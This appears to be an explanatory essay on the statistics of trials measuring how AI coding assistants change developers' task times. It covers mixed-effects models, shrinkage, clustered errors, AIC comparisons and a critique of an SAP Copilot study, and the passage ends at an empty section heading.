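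Paradis and colleagues chose their preferred version by how well it fitted the data. This choice lowered the estimate, so they did not pick the most flattering version. But a team that fits several versions before selecting one can end up choosing its result, even unintentionally. It is safer to name the covariates in advance and report both the unadjusted and adjusted estimates.

When researchers haven't randomised AI use, they need covariates to remove confounding as well as to improve precision. Borg and colleagues decided what to adjust for by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph included the possibility that less skilled Java programmers might prefer AI and also write different code, so they adjusted for Java skill. They also adjusted for whether people had finished in one sitting, because breaks greatly affected the recorded times.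 That adjustment is reasonable for improving precision, but people reported their breaks after the task, and difficult code might itself make someone take a break.

### Several tasks from each developer

If a developer's first task takes longer than expected, the second probably will too. She may be less experienced, more thorough or working on a project with slow tests. Her tasks are therefore not independent, and we learn less about developers in general from ten of her tasks than from one task by each of ten developers.

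Suppose three developers each do four tasks, and a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each one.

| Developer | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Typical without | Typical with | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 30, 36 | 24 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 |
| B | 50, 72 | 27, 48 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 |
| C | 120 | 100, 120, 144 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 |

No developer was typically slower with AI, yet the six tasks with AI took 39% longer on average than the six without (77.2 minutes against 55.5). The raw comparison is misleading because, as a result of the coin flips, three of the six AI-allowed tasks were done by C, who is slow in both conditions. Taking logs doesn't solve this, since a raw comparison of log times still shows tasks with AI taking 29% longer.

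A developer-adjusted comparison looks only at differences within each person. The log ratios for A, B and C are −0.223, −0.511 and 0. B's two tasks in each condition are more informative than a split of three and one, so B gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.75. The weighted average is

(0.75 × −0.223 + 1 × −0.511 + 0.75 × 0) / 2.5 = −0.271

which means 24% less time. A regression with a separate baseline for each developer gives exactly this answer. Statisticians call these baselines fixed effects.

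A mixed-effects model treats the three baselines as a sample from a larger population of developers. It assumes that the baselines are normally distributed and estimates their standard deviation, which is 0.79 in log time for these data. Tasks by the same developer have a standard deviation of only 0.24 after the model accounts for AI.

| Analysis of log time | Coefficient for AI | Standard error | Change in time |
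|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 0.255 | 0.40 | 29% more |
| Separate baseline for each developer | −0.271 | 0.15 | 24% less |
| Mixed-effects model | −0.256 | 0.15 | 23% less |

The mixed-effects estimate is slightly closer to the raw one because it also uses comparisons between developers. It gives these comparisons less weight the more the developers' speeds differ, and these three differ so much that the weight is almost zero. If they all worked at about the same speed, the model would give nearly the same answer as the raw comparison.

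Even with these methods, 12 tasks are too few for a good trial. The interval for the mixed-effects model runs from about 43% less time to 5% more, and it should be wider still, because data from only three developers can't give a reliable estimate of how much developers vary.

### Adding tasks and experience

In their test of an early code generator, Xu and colleagues had both several exercises from each person and several people on each exercise. They used this formula:

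completion_time = experience + uses_plugin + (1|user) + (1|task)

The last two terms are random effects, written in the notation of the statistics program R. The term (1|user) gives each person a shift up or down from the average time, and (1|task) does the same for each exercise. Experience and the plugin each have a fixed effect, a single coefficient that applies to everyone.

Experience and the plugin explained only 0.4% of the variation in times. Adding differences between people and between exercises to the model raised this to 64%, and the standard error of the plugin's estimated effect was 3.3 minutes. Without those differences in the model, it would have been about 5 minutes, and reaching the same precision would have taken roughly two and a half times as many exercises.

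Xu and colleagues modelled time in seconds instead of log time, so their model assumes the plugin adds or saves the same number of seconds on a ten-minute exercise as on a two-hour one. They also removed the most extreme 1% of values, which matters less with logs. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2026) modelled log time with the same two random effects in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, a study at the software company SAP.

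A model can estimate a separate effect for each task only if several people do the same task. In METR's trial, each task was a different piece of real work that one developer did once. No model can then distinguish a task that took long because it was hard from one that took long by chance, so the forecast of the task's duration has to be used as a proxy for difficulty.

Experience raises another problem. More experienced people may be faster overall, and the same person may be faster in areas she knows well. A single coefficient mixes these two comparisons, and it can be biased because random effects assume that people's baselines are unrelated to the other variables in the model. Xu and colleagues therefore also fitted this version:

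completion_time = experience_btw + experience_wi + uses_plugin + (1|user) + (1|task)

The first term is a person's average experience across all types of exercise. The second is how far their experience with this type is above or below that average. Someone who rates herself 5 for web scraping and 1 for machine learning has an average of 3, with deviations of +2 and −2. In this case, both versions led to the same conclusions.

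Random assignment protects the AI coefficient from this bias because a coin flip is unrelated to the developer's speed. In data from ordinary work, fast developers may choose AI more often, so analysts should split AI use into two terms in the same way. The first is the share of tasks on which each developer uses AI. The second is the difference between her AI use on a given task and that share, and only this term compares developers with themselves.

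### Letting the effect differ between developers

The models so far allow developers to work at different speeds but assume that AI changes everyone's time by the same percentage. Reinhart, who turned METR's data into a statistics exercise, asks students whether they should drop that assumption. The usual way is to add a random slope:

log(T) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast without AI) + (1 + AI|developer) + error

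Each developer now has their own baseline and AI effect. The coefficient b is the average effect, and the model also estimates how much developers' effects vary around it.

The alternative is to estimate each developer's effect separately, as Becker and colleagues did when they found 12 developers slowed down and four sped up. Given the variation in METR's data, the estimated effect for a developer with 15 tasks has a standard error of about 0.31 in log time. If AI slowed everyone down by exactly 19%, four or five of 16 such developers would still seem faster with AI, and the largest apparent saving would be about 32%, compared with 38% in the trial. The individual results are therefore close to what we would expect if all 16 had the same true effect, although they don't rule out real differences.

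A random slope deals with this noise through shrinkage, which moves each individual estimate towards the average. The share of the distance from the average that an estimate keeps is

s² / (s² + SE²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error of that developer's own estimate. An estimate keeps more of its distance if developers really differ or if the developer contributed many tasks.

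Suppose the true effects in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 0.2. B's own estimate has a standard error of about 0.25, so shrinkage reduces its distance from the average to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0625), or 39%, of the original distance. The estimates for A and C have slightly larger standard errors, so their distances shrink to about 32%.

| Developer | Own estimate | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
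| A | 20% less time | 22% less |
| B | 40% less time | 30% less |
| C | No change | 16% less |

The same calculation shows how little we can conclude from Quentin Anthony's 38% reduction in task time in METR's trial. If his estimate has a standard error of 0.31, the figure for a developer with 15 tasks, and true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15 across developers, the shrunken estimate is that he took 5% longer with AI. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the shrunken estimate is that he took 13% less time. Whether we conclude that AI helped him therefore depends heavily on how much its effect varies between developers, which a trial of 16 people can't measure precisely.

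Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can be unfair to someone who is truly exceptional, because it pulls their estimate towards the average. More tasks from that person would lower the standard error, so their estimate would shrink less.

Random slopes are also hard to fit. With few developers, the software may fail to find a solution or may estimate the variation between developers as exactly zero, which usually means that there is too little data to estimate it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* gives the risk of such failures as a reason for starting with a small model. It added terms only when they improved AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

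A model can also have too few random effects. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* describes random intercepts for participants and pieces of code, but no random slope for AI. Each participant made about 67 of the study's 8,048 button presses on each piece of code, all 67 in the same condition. If someone was tired during one piece, all 67 would be slow. A model that treats them as independent evidence about AI may give too small a p-value.

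### Clustered standard errors

Correlation between tasks by the same developer matters most when researchers assign each developer to one condition for all tasks. Suppose 16 developers do 15 tasks each, half the developers can use AI on every task and the other half on none, and the durations of two tasks by the same developer have a correlation of 0.3. The 240 tasks then provide only as much information as about 46 independent tasks, since 240 / (1 + 14 × 0.3) ≈ 46. An analysis that treats all 240 as independent gives a standard error less than half as large as it should be.

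Clustered standard errors allow for correlation between a developer's tasks without modelling its source. The calculation adds up each developer's errors, weighted by how much each task affects the estimate, and then measures how these totals vary between developers. If one person's tasks are all slow together, their errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Stewart and colleagues took a similar approach to three design tasks from each participant. They used generalised estimating equations, which estimate one average effect across all participants and adjust the standard errors for repeated measurements.

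When a coin flip assigns each task to a condition, a slow developer adds long times to both conditions, so much of the problem disappears. But AI may still affect developers differently, which matters if the result is supposed to apply to people outside the trial. If the true effects in METR's trial had a standard deviation of 0.3 across developers, a different 16 developers could have had a noticeably different average effect. Allowing for this would widen the interval so that it runs from roughly 4% less time to 47% more.

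Becker and colleagues used HC3 standard errors in their main analysis instead of clustering by developer. HC3 standard errors allow some tasks to be more variable than others and correct for tasks with an unusually strong influence on the estimate, but they treat all tasks as independent. Becker and colleagues argued that the statistical literature doesn't necessarily recommend clustering in their case, because they randomized tasks rather than developers and the 16 developers were not a random sample from any population. They accept that clustering is appropriate for anyone willing to treat the developers as a random sample.

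That reasoning is sound for a claim about these 16 developers. Most readers want to know about other experienced developers, though, and a clustered interval is more relevant to that question. Clustered standard errors gave similar results here, including in two versions that correct for their tendency to be too small with as few as 16 developers.

The paper's widest interval came from a two-stage bootstrap, which draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks in the same way from each chosen developer, recalculates the effect, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on who took part and which tasks they did. It can't show what the effect would have been for kinds of developers who weren't in the study.

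### Gamma and Bayesian models

A gamma model with a log link models the logarithm of the average time, whereas METR's regression models the average of the log times. Its coefficient is still converted with exp(b), but the result is a ratio of average times even if AI changes the spread. In the earlier example with spreads of 0.7 and 0.9, the gamma model would estimate about 6% more time, not 10% less. However, a few very long tasks can influence its estimate more than they would in METR's regression.

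*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) used this kind of model to compare a chatbot with a dashboard for decisions in industrial work. It reports effects directly as time ratios, such as one task taking 3.58 times as long as another (interval 3.22 to 3.97). It also gives bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling whole participants. A team that mainly cares about total hours should consider this kind of model or report the plain ratio of average times next to the log result.

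Bayesian models combine the data with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. They can use any of the distributions above. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) counted task duration in whole minutes and modelled it with a negative binomial distribution. This distribution suits counts that vary more than simple random events would, and here the variance was 7.2 times the mean. The prior for each effect was a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On a log scale, this allows anything from about a seventh of the time to seven times as much, so it does little to constrain the result.

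A Bayesian model can also describe the spread of log times directly. Borg and colleagues let this spread depend on how much people had interrupted their work. A single model that similarly let the spread differ between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks would estimate both the typical and the average effect.

Priors matter much more when the question can't be answered from the data. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* examines what METR's first result implies about repeated trials with other developers and methods. A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the analysis takes this information from collections of medical and economic experiments. The estimated probability that AI slows developers down on average across such trials is 66% to 79%, depending on the prior. With one of the economic priors, the plausible average effects range from about 55% less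 time to 193% more.

That very wide range is compatible with METR's interval because the extra uncertainty is about other settings. For the conditions of the trial itself, the reanalysis moves the estimate by only one or two percentage points. Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from the prior, and medical trials may be a poor guide to how much the effect of AI varies between programming projects. But readers who apply the 19% to their own company assume that the effect doesn't vary at all, which is surely worse.

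Log times may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Korenblit found that when people repeatedly attempted the same tasks, even the logs of their times had a long tail of slow attempts. A Student-t distribution, which allows for more outliers, predicted held-out log times better than a normal distribution did. The Weibull distribution, a common choice in survival analysis, did worse than either. With a Student-t model, a few extreme times have less influence on the estimated effect of AI, but analysts should first check whether those times are recording errors or serious failures that the trial should count.

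### What to report

A paper should give readers enough to see whether its model suits the data and whether another reasonable model would change the answer.

- The average, the median and the standard deviation of log time in each condition, before any adjustment. If the spreads differ, the paper should report both the typical and the average effect.
- The number of developers and tasks, and how many tasks each developer did in each condition.
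- The full formula, the base of the logarithm, and when researchers measured each covariate. The paper should also state which parts they chose before seeing the results.
- A plot of the errors against the predicted times, which shows whether the model fits long tasks worse than short ones, and one that compares the errors with a bell curve.
- The estimated variation between developers, between tasks and in the effect of AI, with any warnings from the software that the model didn't converge.
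- The result without each developer in turn, and without the longest tasks. If one person's removal changes the sign, readers should know.
- The effect of any exclusions. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* removed the 2.6% of measurements taken while participants were typing to the chatbot, and reports that keeping them would have raised its estimate from 11.2% to 13.5%.
- Intervals with and without clustering by developer, and a sentence on whether the claim is about the people in the trial or about others like them.

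## Comparing duration models with likelihood-ratio tests and AIC

Researchers often have several plausible models for the same task times. One might include only a baseline for each developer, another might add the AI condition, and a third might add the type of task. Researchers can compare how well these models fit using the likelihood-ratio test and the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Both can help them choose covariates, but neither measures how much time AI saves.

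### Likelihood

A model of log time gives each task a bell curve of plausible values, highest at the most probable ones. If the tasks are independent, the likelihood, L, is the product of the heights of these curves at the observed log times. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the coefficients and spread that make L as large as possible.

Take the invented trial with three developers and 12 tasks. A model of log time with a separate baseline for each developer and no AI term has a likelihood of 1.41. Adding the AI term raises it to 9.92, about seven times as high. (A likelihood can exceed 1 because the height of a curve isn't a probability.)

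The smaller model is nested in the larger one, meaning that the two are identical when the AI coefficient is zero. The larger model can therefore never fit worse, and even a useless term will improve the fit slightly by picking up chance variation. The likelihood-ratio test and AIC are both ways to check whether the improvement is bigger than that.

### The test, the score and the link between them

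The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the log likelihoods:

χ² = 2 × (ln L of the larger model − ln L of the smaller model)

In the invented trial, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × (2.295 − 0.346) = 3.90. If the added terms are useless and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each added parameter. With one added parameter, the probability of a value of 3.90 or more is 0.048.

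The formula for AIC is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters that the model estimates. Hyndman, in *AIC calculations*, includes the variance of the errors in that number, but some software doesn't, so it is safest to take all the scores from the same program. Lower scores are better. As Müller, Scealy and Welsh (2013), in *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models*, explain, AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict a fresh set of data. A model looks too good on the data used to fit it, and the 2k roughly corrects for this.

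Without the AI term, the invented trial's model has four parameters (three baselines and the error variance) and an AIC of 7.31. With the term it has five, and an AIC of 5.41. The fall of 1.90 is the chi-squared statistic minus 2. In general, if the larger model has q more parameters,

fall in AIC = (2k − 2 ln L of the smaller) − (2(k + q) − 2 ln L of the larger) = χ² − 2q

For nested models, choosing the lower AIC is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test whose threshold depends on the number of added parameters. Sutherland, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Practical advice on variable selection and reporting using Akaike information criterion*, point out that one extra parameter lowers AIC whenever the likelihood-ratio statistic (χ²) exceeds 2, which corresponds to p < 0.157 rather than the usual 0.05. They simulated 1,000 datasets containing a variable with no effect, and the model that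 included it had the lowest AIC in 12.8% of them. The p-value threshold is about 0.11 for three added parameters and 0.075 for five. With eight or more, AIC is stricter than a test at the 5% level.

Adding a useless variable to the best model can raise its AIC by at most 2, so analysts who treat all models within 2 points of the best one as well supported would include the larger model too.

### The link in a real study

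Brandebusemeyer and colleagues report both statistics for their study of Copilot use at SAP, so readers can check the formula. "Type of AI use" means whether a developer used no AI, suggestions only, chat only, or both on a task.

| Outcome | Term added | Added parameters, q | χ² | AIC without and with the term | Fall in AIC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log task duration | Task category | 5 | 20.04 | 398.32, 388.29 | 10.03 | 0.001 |
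| Task completion | Type of AI use | 3 | 7.44 | 225.35, 223.91 | 1.44 | 0.059 |
| Task completion | Task category | 5 | 21.69 | 235.60, 223.91 | 11.69 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived workload | Type of AI use | 3 | 32.02 | 429.03, 403.01 | 26.02 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived workload | Task category | 5 | 11.30 | 404.31, 403.01 | 1.30 | 0.046 |

In the first row, 20.04 − 10 gives 10.04, which matches the fall of 10.03 apart from rounding. The other rows match too.

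A fall of 10.03 in AIC means that, after the penalty for extra parameters, the model with task categories has about 150 times as much support as the one without, since exp(10.03/2) ≈ 150. This justifies keeping task category in the duration model and saying that some categories took longer than others. Readers need the coefficients to find out which ones took longer and by how much.

The p-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence, though. Participants produced about 250 task times, but on only 12 tasks, two in each category. If debugging tasks took longer, that might be because of the two that the researchers picked. The chi-squared distribution is a large-sample approximation, and the relevant sample for a difference between categories is the 12 tasks. In a balanced trial with this design, the same χ² would correspond to a p-value of about 0.035 under an exact F test.

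*Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) describes likelihood-ratio tests of fixed effects as anti-conservative, meaning they give significant results too often. The invented trial also has this problem. The likelihood-ratio test gives p = 0.048 for the AI term, but a t-test that allows for the small sample gives p = 0.12. AICc, a small-sample version of AIC with a heavier penalty, rises from 13.0 to 15.4 when the AI term is added, so it favors the model without the term, whereas AIC favors the model with it.

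Adding type of AI use to the completion model lowers AIC by 1.44, which gives the larger model about twice the support of the smaller one. An analyst who wants to predict which tasks people will complete could reasonably keep the term. But the likelihood-ratio test doesn't rule out that completion was unrelated to the type of use. Developers also chose how they used AI, so even a much larger fall in AIC wouldn't show that chat helped them finish.

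In the last row, AIC falls by less (1.30), but the p-value is just below 0.05 because the comparison involves five parameters instead of three. Researchers who switch between the two criteria could present either result as stronger, so they should choose a criterion in advance.

### The same tasks and the same outcome

Models are comparable only if researchers fit them to the same rows of data. Most software silently drops any row with a missing value, so adding a covariate can shrink the dataset. In METR's first trial, developers rated their familiarity with the type of task only for the second half of the tasks. Judging from the published interval, −2 ln L for all 246 tasks should be about 460. For a model that included the familiarity ratings, it would be around 230 because the model would use about half the tasks, so its AIC would look far better even if the ratings were useless. Fitting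 both models only to tasks with complete data avoids this problem.

Models compared by AIC must also have the same outcome. Basha, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2026) break this rule in *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development*, a study of gender differences among 39 students, who did one Python task with an AI tool and another with the internet but no AI. They report an AIC of 501.8 for their model of completion time, −141.3 for basic correctness and −89.9 for correctness on harder test cases. They conclude from these values that the model of basic correctness has the "best relative fit" and that the high value for time reflects more unexplained variation.

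These AIC values can't support that conclusion, because they depend on the units. If the researchers had entered the times in seconds instead of minutes, AIC would have risen by 2 ln 60, or about 8.2, for every task, and by several hundred in total, with no change in the model's predictions. Correctness is a proportion between 0 and 1, and values in such a narrow range can easily give a negative AIC. Basha and colleagues also report that fixed effects explain 23% of the variation in time and 34% to 38% of the variation in correctness. Those shares don't depend on units, so they are better evidence for the same claim. The mistake doesn't affect the study's findings about gender or AI, which come from other tests.

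### Log time and raw time

Time in minutes and log time count as different outcomes too, but here a simple correction makes the scores comparable. One minute covers a much smaller stretch of the log scale on a long task than on a short one. To turn a curve over log time into a curve over minutes, we therefore divide its height by the task time T. This subtracts ln(T) from the log likelihood for every task, so

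corrected AIC = AIC of the log-time model + 2 × the sum of ln(T) over all tasks

In the invented trial, the model with baselines and an AI term has an AIC of 5.4 for log time and 104.1 for minutes. Adding the correction of 95.8 brings the log-time model to 101.2. The log-time model still fits better, but by 2.9 points instead of 99.

Comparing AICs between models of raw and logged outcomes without correction is an old mistake. In *AIC for lognormal model*, Ripley (2006) replied to a researcher whose linear model had an AIC of 19,760, compared with −7,862 for the same model with a logged outcome. A third model had an AIC of 18,703, which puzzled the researcher because plots showed that it fitted much better than the log model.

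Correcting a log model's AIC for the log transformation sometimes changes which model has the lower AIC. In R-bloggers' *Comparing additive and multiplicative regressions using AIC in R*, the log model's AIC is −44.6 before the correction and 145.1 after it, while the raw model's is 142.8.

A gamma model with a log link can be compared with an ordinary model of minutes without correction, because its outcome is still time in minutes. Bolker (2022) says in *compare fit of GLMM with different link/family* that comparing different distributions with AIC is generally fine as long as the outcome is untransformed.

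### Restricted maximum likelihood

Mixed-effects software often uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML) by default. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the spread in small samples because it doesn't adjust for estimating the coefficients from the same data. In the invented trial, it gives a standard deviation of 0.20 for one developer's log times, while a method with the REML adjustment gives 0.24.

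REML makes this adjustment by using only the part of the data that doesn't depend on the fixed effects. Adding a fixed effect, such as AI or task category, changes that part, so the REML likelihoods of the two models describe different data. *Teaching Longitudinal Linear Mixed Models End-to-End* (2025) therefore uses ordinary maximum likelihood to compare models with different fixed effects. Analysts can refit the final model with REML before reporting it.

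Not everyone follows this rule. Müller and colleagues note that the statistics program SAS calculates an AIC from REML, but consider it unclear how well this works. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026) reports that recent studies suggest REML often leads to similar choices, but still uses ordinary likelihood because the theory supports it.

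### Testing random effects

Researchers may also want to test whether developers differ in their baselines or in how much AI helps them. This is harder because a variance can't be negative. If developers don't differ, the estimated variance will be exactly zero in about half of all trials, and χ² will be zero too. The usual chi-squared distribution doesn't include this spike at zero, so its p-values are too large. For a single variance, halving the p-value is approximately right. For example, a χ² of 3.0 gives 0.083 by the usual method and 0.042 after halving. For more complicated cases, analysts can simulate many datasets from the smaller model and count how often χ² is at least as large as the one they observed.

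AIC has a related problem because it counts the variance between developers as one parameter, although that variance represents a separate shift for each developer. Conditional AIC estimates how well the model would predict new tasks by the same developers, while ordinary AIC estimates how well it would predict new tasks by new developers. *Conditional Model Selection in Mixed-Effects Models with cAIC4* (2018) repeats the advice to choose between them according to the research question. *A unifying theory for the evaluation of conditional Akaike information* (2024) cites studies in which conditional AIC was more reliable for selecting mixed-effects models, while ordinary AIC led to models that left out too much.

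Leaving out needed random effects is a serious risk in a trial of AI tools. Even if AI helps some developers more than others, a random slope for AI may not lower AIC when the trial has few developers. If researchers drop the slope for that reason, the interval around AI's estimated effect no longer allows for differences between developers that the trial was too small to detect. It's better to choose the random effects based on the design of the trial.

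### A better fit is not a larger effect

Adding AI use to a duration model can lower AIC substantially even when the effect is tiny, if the dataset is big. If log times have a standard deviation of 0.6 and AI cuts task times by 2%, AIC would typically fall by about 26 in a trial with 100,000 tasks. If AI cuts times by 30% but the trial has only 30 tasks, the typical fall is about 0.5. The time ratio and its confidence interval show how much AI changes task times.

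AIC also can't show whether AI caused a difference in time. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found that adding the type and amount of Copilot use to their duration model improved its fit, and write that this suggests use "had an impact on the task durations". But people may send more prompts on tasks that are already going badly. The number of prompts would then help to predict the duration even if prompts had no effect on it. AIC would be the same under either explanation, because it measures only prediction. A causal claim has to be justified by how the researchers assigned the conditions.

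All the candidate models may fit badly, including the one with the lowest AIC, so researchers still need to plot the errors. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has the same limits, but its penalty per parameter is ln(n) instead of 2, where n is the sample size, so using it usually leads to a model with fewer terms.

### Keeping the AI term

The AI term should stay in the model even if it raises AIC, because the purpose of the trial is to estimate it. Removing it fixes the time ratio at exactly 1, with no uncertainty. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, the plugin's estimated effect was so close to zero that including it raises AIC by almost 2. Choosing the model strictly by AIC would have removed the term and the interval around it, which was the trial's main result.

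Researchers who report the AI effect only when including it lowers AIC will also exaggerate it. For a single coefficient, this happens when the estimate is more than about 1.41 standard errors from zero. If AI cuts task time by 10% and the standard error is 0.1 in log time, about 37% of trials would keep the term, and their estimates would average a saving of about 18%.

The intervals would be wrong too. If AI has no effect, AIC would still keep the AI term in 15.7% of trials. These include the 5% of all trials in which the estimate is so far from zero that the 95% interval excludes the true value. So among the trials that report an AI effect, nearly a third of the intervals (5 out of 15.7) would exclude the true value, instead of the nominal 5%.

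Keeping the AI term in every model avoids this error, but choosing the other covariates by their fit, as Paradis and colleagues did for Google's trial, can still make the interval too narrow. The interval around their preferred estimate was calculated as if they had chosen that regression in advance, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a slightly different group of engineers might have led them to a different regression and estimate.

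Sutherland and colleagues show 85% intervals next to the usual 95% ones because an 85% interval excludes zero at about the point where AIC keeps a variable. However, an 85% interval is narrower, so it misses the true effect more often than a 95% interval does.

Specifying the whole model in advance avoids the problem. Researchers who can't do that can bootstrap the developers and repeat the whole analysis on each sample, including the choice of covariates, so that the confidence interval includes the uncertainty from choosing the model. They can also average the estimates from several models, giving more weight to those with a lower AIC, or use some developers' data to choose the covariates and the rest to estimate the effect of AI. Splitting the data is the easiest of these methods to explain, but few trials of AI assistants have enough developers to do it.

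## When developers choose how to use the AI: a Copilot study at SAP

Researchers can control who has access to an AI assistant but still let developers decide how to use it. At the software company SAP, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues compared tasks on which developers used Copilot's suggestions, its chat, both or neither. They concluded that moderate use of either suggestions or chat saves time, but that using either heavily, or using both, loses much of the benefit. However, the developers chose how to use Copilot and could change their approach partway through a task that was going badly. Slow tasks may therefore have led to heavy use, rather than the other way around.

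### Two sessions of six tasks

The 22 participants worked at two SAP sites in California. Nearly all were software developers, and all knew Java. Each had one session in a meeting room at the start of the four-day study and another at the end, with ordinary work in between. A session had six short tasks: writing code, debugging, documenting code, writing unit tests, summarising an email or a recorded meeting, and brainstorming, for example about team-building activities. The researchers took the programming tasks from HumanEval-X, a public collection of small exercises, and picked ones of similar length and complexity. Each participant did the tasks in a random order.

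Half of the participants (group A) had to do the first session without Copilot. Everyone had it otherwise.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Copilot disallowed | Copilot allowed |
| Group B | Copilot allowed | Copilot allowed |

Copilot ran on GPT-4o by default. After each task, the developers rated their workload on six scales, such as mental demand and frustration, and then watched a one-minute nature video to recover. The researchers labelled about 66 hours of screen recordings, noting how long each task took and how many suggestions and chat prompts it involved.

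Group A always had Copilot second, so any improvement could also come from practice, including getting used to the laptop's German keyboard, which had some keys in unfamiliar places. Group B shows how much people improve when their access to Copilot stays the same. If group A's times fell by 25% between the sessions and group B's by 10%, the time ratio for Copilot would be 0.75/0.90, or 0.83, a saving of 17%.

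### The published result

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues took a different route. They first tested whether task times differed between the two sessions or between the two groups. Neither difference was statistically significant, so they analysed all the tasks together and sorted them by how the developer had used Copilot. Their model was

log(duration) = kind of use + number of suggestions + number of prompts + task category + rated workload + (1|participant) + (1|task)

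The estimates compare each kind of use with no use of Copilot.

| Copilot use | Reduction in log time | Standard error | Change in time | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.44 | 0.120 | 36% less | 19% to 49% less | 0.002 |
| Suggestions only | 0.46 | 0.159 | 37% less | 14% to 54% less | 0.022 |
| Both | 0.223 | 0.170 | 20% less | 43% less to 12% more | 0.556 |

(The p-values include a correction for making several comparisons. The intervals, which follow from the standard errors, don't.)

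The researchers also plotted average task times by the number of suggestions or chat prompts, and compared them with the average of 342.6 seconds for tasks without Copilot. Tasks with up to 13 suggestions, or up to six prompts, were faster on average than tasks without Copilot. Beyond those numbers, most average times were longer.

The Hasso Plattner Institute, where the lead author works, summarised the study as showing that moderate use increases efficiency and that overly intensive or combined use can reduce the benefit. A follow-up by Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, turned this into a rule of thumb, recommending Copilot's suggestions for coding that needs little context, and chat for debugging, brainstorming and anything that needs explanation. It also advises developers to choose one before they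 start, to avoid switching between them.

### Significant against not significant

Chat alone and suggestions alone each gave a significant time saving, but the combination didn't. When Brandebusemeyer and colleagues compared the three kinds of use with one another, they found no significant differences in time, so the results don't show that the combination works less well.

*The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005) calls this mistake common in applied research. A later post on the same blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives an example with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The first looks like strong evidence and the second like none, but the estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the two experiments are equally precise, the difference between the estimates is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, which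 can easily happen by chance.

The SAP figures are almost the same as in that example. The estimate for suggestions alone is 2.9 standard errors from zero, and the estimate for combined use is 1.3. The estimates differ by 0.24 in log time, so tasks with combined use took about 27% longer than tasks with suggestions alone. Judging from the published standard errors, this difference has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so combined use could have taken anywhere from about 15% less time to 90% more than suggestions alone.

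The evidence on workload is better because the researchers directly compared combined use with suggestions alone. Developers rated tasks with combined use as significantly more demanding (p = 0.006). But we still can't tell whether combined use made the work more demanding or whether demanding work led developers to try both.

### Hard tasks attract prompts

Suppose AI saves 20% of the time on every task, and developers send one prompt on easy tasks and six on hard ones because they have more questions about the hard ones.

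| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes without AI | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Minutes with AI | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Prompts sent | 1 | 6 | |
| True effect of AI | 20% less | 20% less | 20% less |
| Apparent effect, against the 12.5-minute average | 68% less | 28% more | |

Developers send more prompts when a task is long. Because of this reverse causation, a plot of these times would make it look as if one prompt saves a lot of time and six prompts waste it. A developer who responded by giving up AI on hard tasks would need 20 minutes for each instead of 16.

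The SAP plot compares averages in the same way, so it can't separate the effect of too many prompts from the effect of hard tasks. It also compares different mixtures of tasks. Developers couldn't use in-code suggestions to summarise a meeting or brainstorm, so the averages for suggestions cover only the four kinds of programming task, while the average without Copilot covers all six. The mixture affects the averages because some kinds of task took longer than others. In the researchers' model, summaries took about 63% longer than coding tasks, and debugging took nearly twice as long.

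Brandebusemeyer and colleagues provide evidence that difficulty affected how people used Copilot. They write that developers who used both suggestions and chat had mostly switched from one to the other after unsatisfying results. In the follow-up, participants who had used both said they preferred suggestions for simple code changes, and chat for debugging or problems that needed more context.

Imagine a developer who spends four minutes on suggestions that don't help, then asks the chat and finishes three minutes later. Her total of seven minutes is longer than the 5.7-minute average without Copilot, but with suggestions alone she might have needed ten. In that case switching saved her time, even though her task would count as evidence against it in the data. She would have been faster still if she had started with chat, so the rule of thumb may be good advice about where to begin, but it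 would have slowed her down if it had kept her from switching once the suggestions had failed.

### Ordinary working days

The same problem affects the data from the days between the sessions, when participants logged and rated 445 ordinary tasks. They rated tasks done with AI higher for both mental load and productivity. But they used AI on 55% of development work and only 8% of meetings, messages and other activities, and development work was also more demanding.

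In the follow-up, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues therefore compared development tasks with one another. Mental load was still higher with AI, at 4.72 compared with 4.14 on a seven-point scale. Productivity was 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without on a six-point scale, a difference about as large as its standard error. (The follow-up also gives an average productivity of 4.57 for all development tasks, which must be an error, because it is well above both of these averages. It is identical to the average for mental load.)

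Developers may have chosen AI for harder tasks, which would explain the higher load. The follow-up considers this less likely, because participants said they used AI for monotonous, routine work. I don't think that rules it out, because the same participants reported frequent use of AI for debugging, which took the longest of the six kinds of task in the sessions. People may also turn to AI when they get stuck on routine work.

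### Why adjusting for prompts doesn't help

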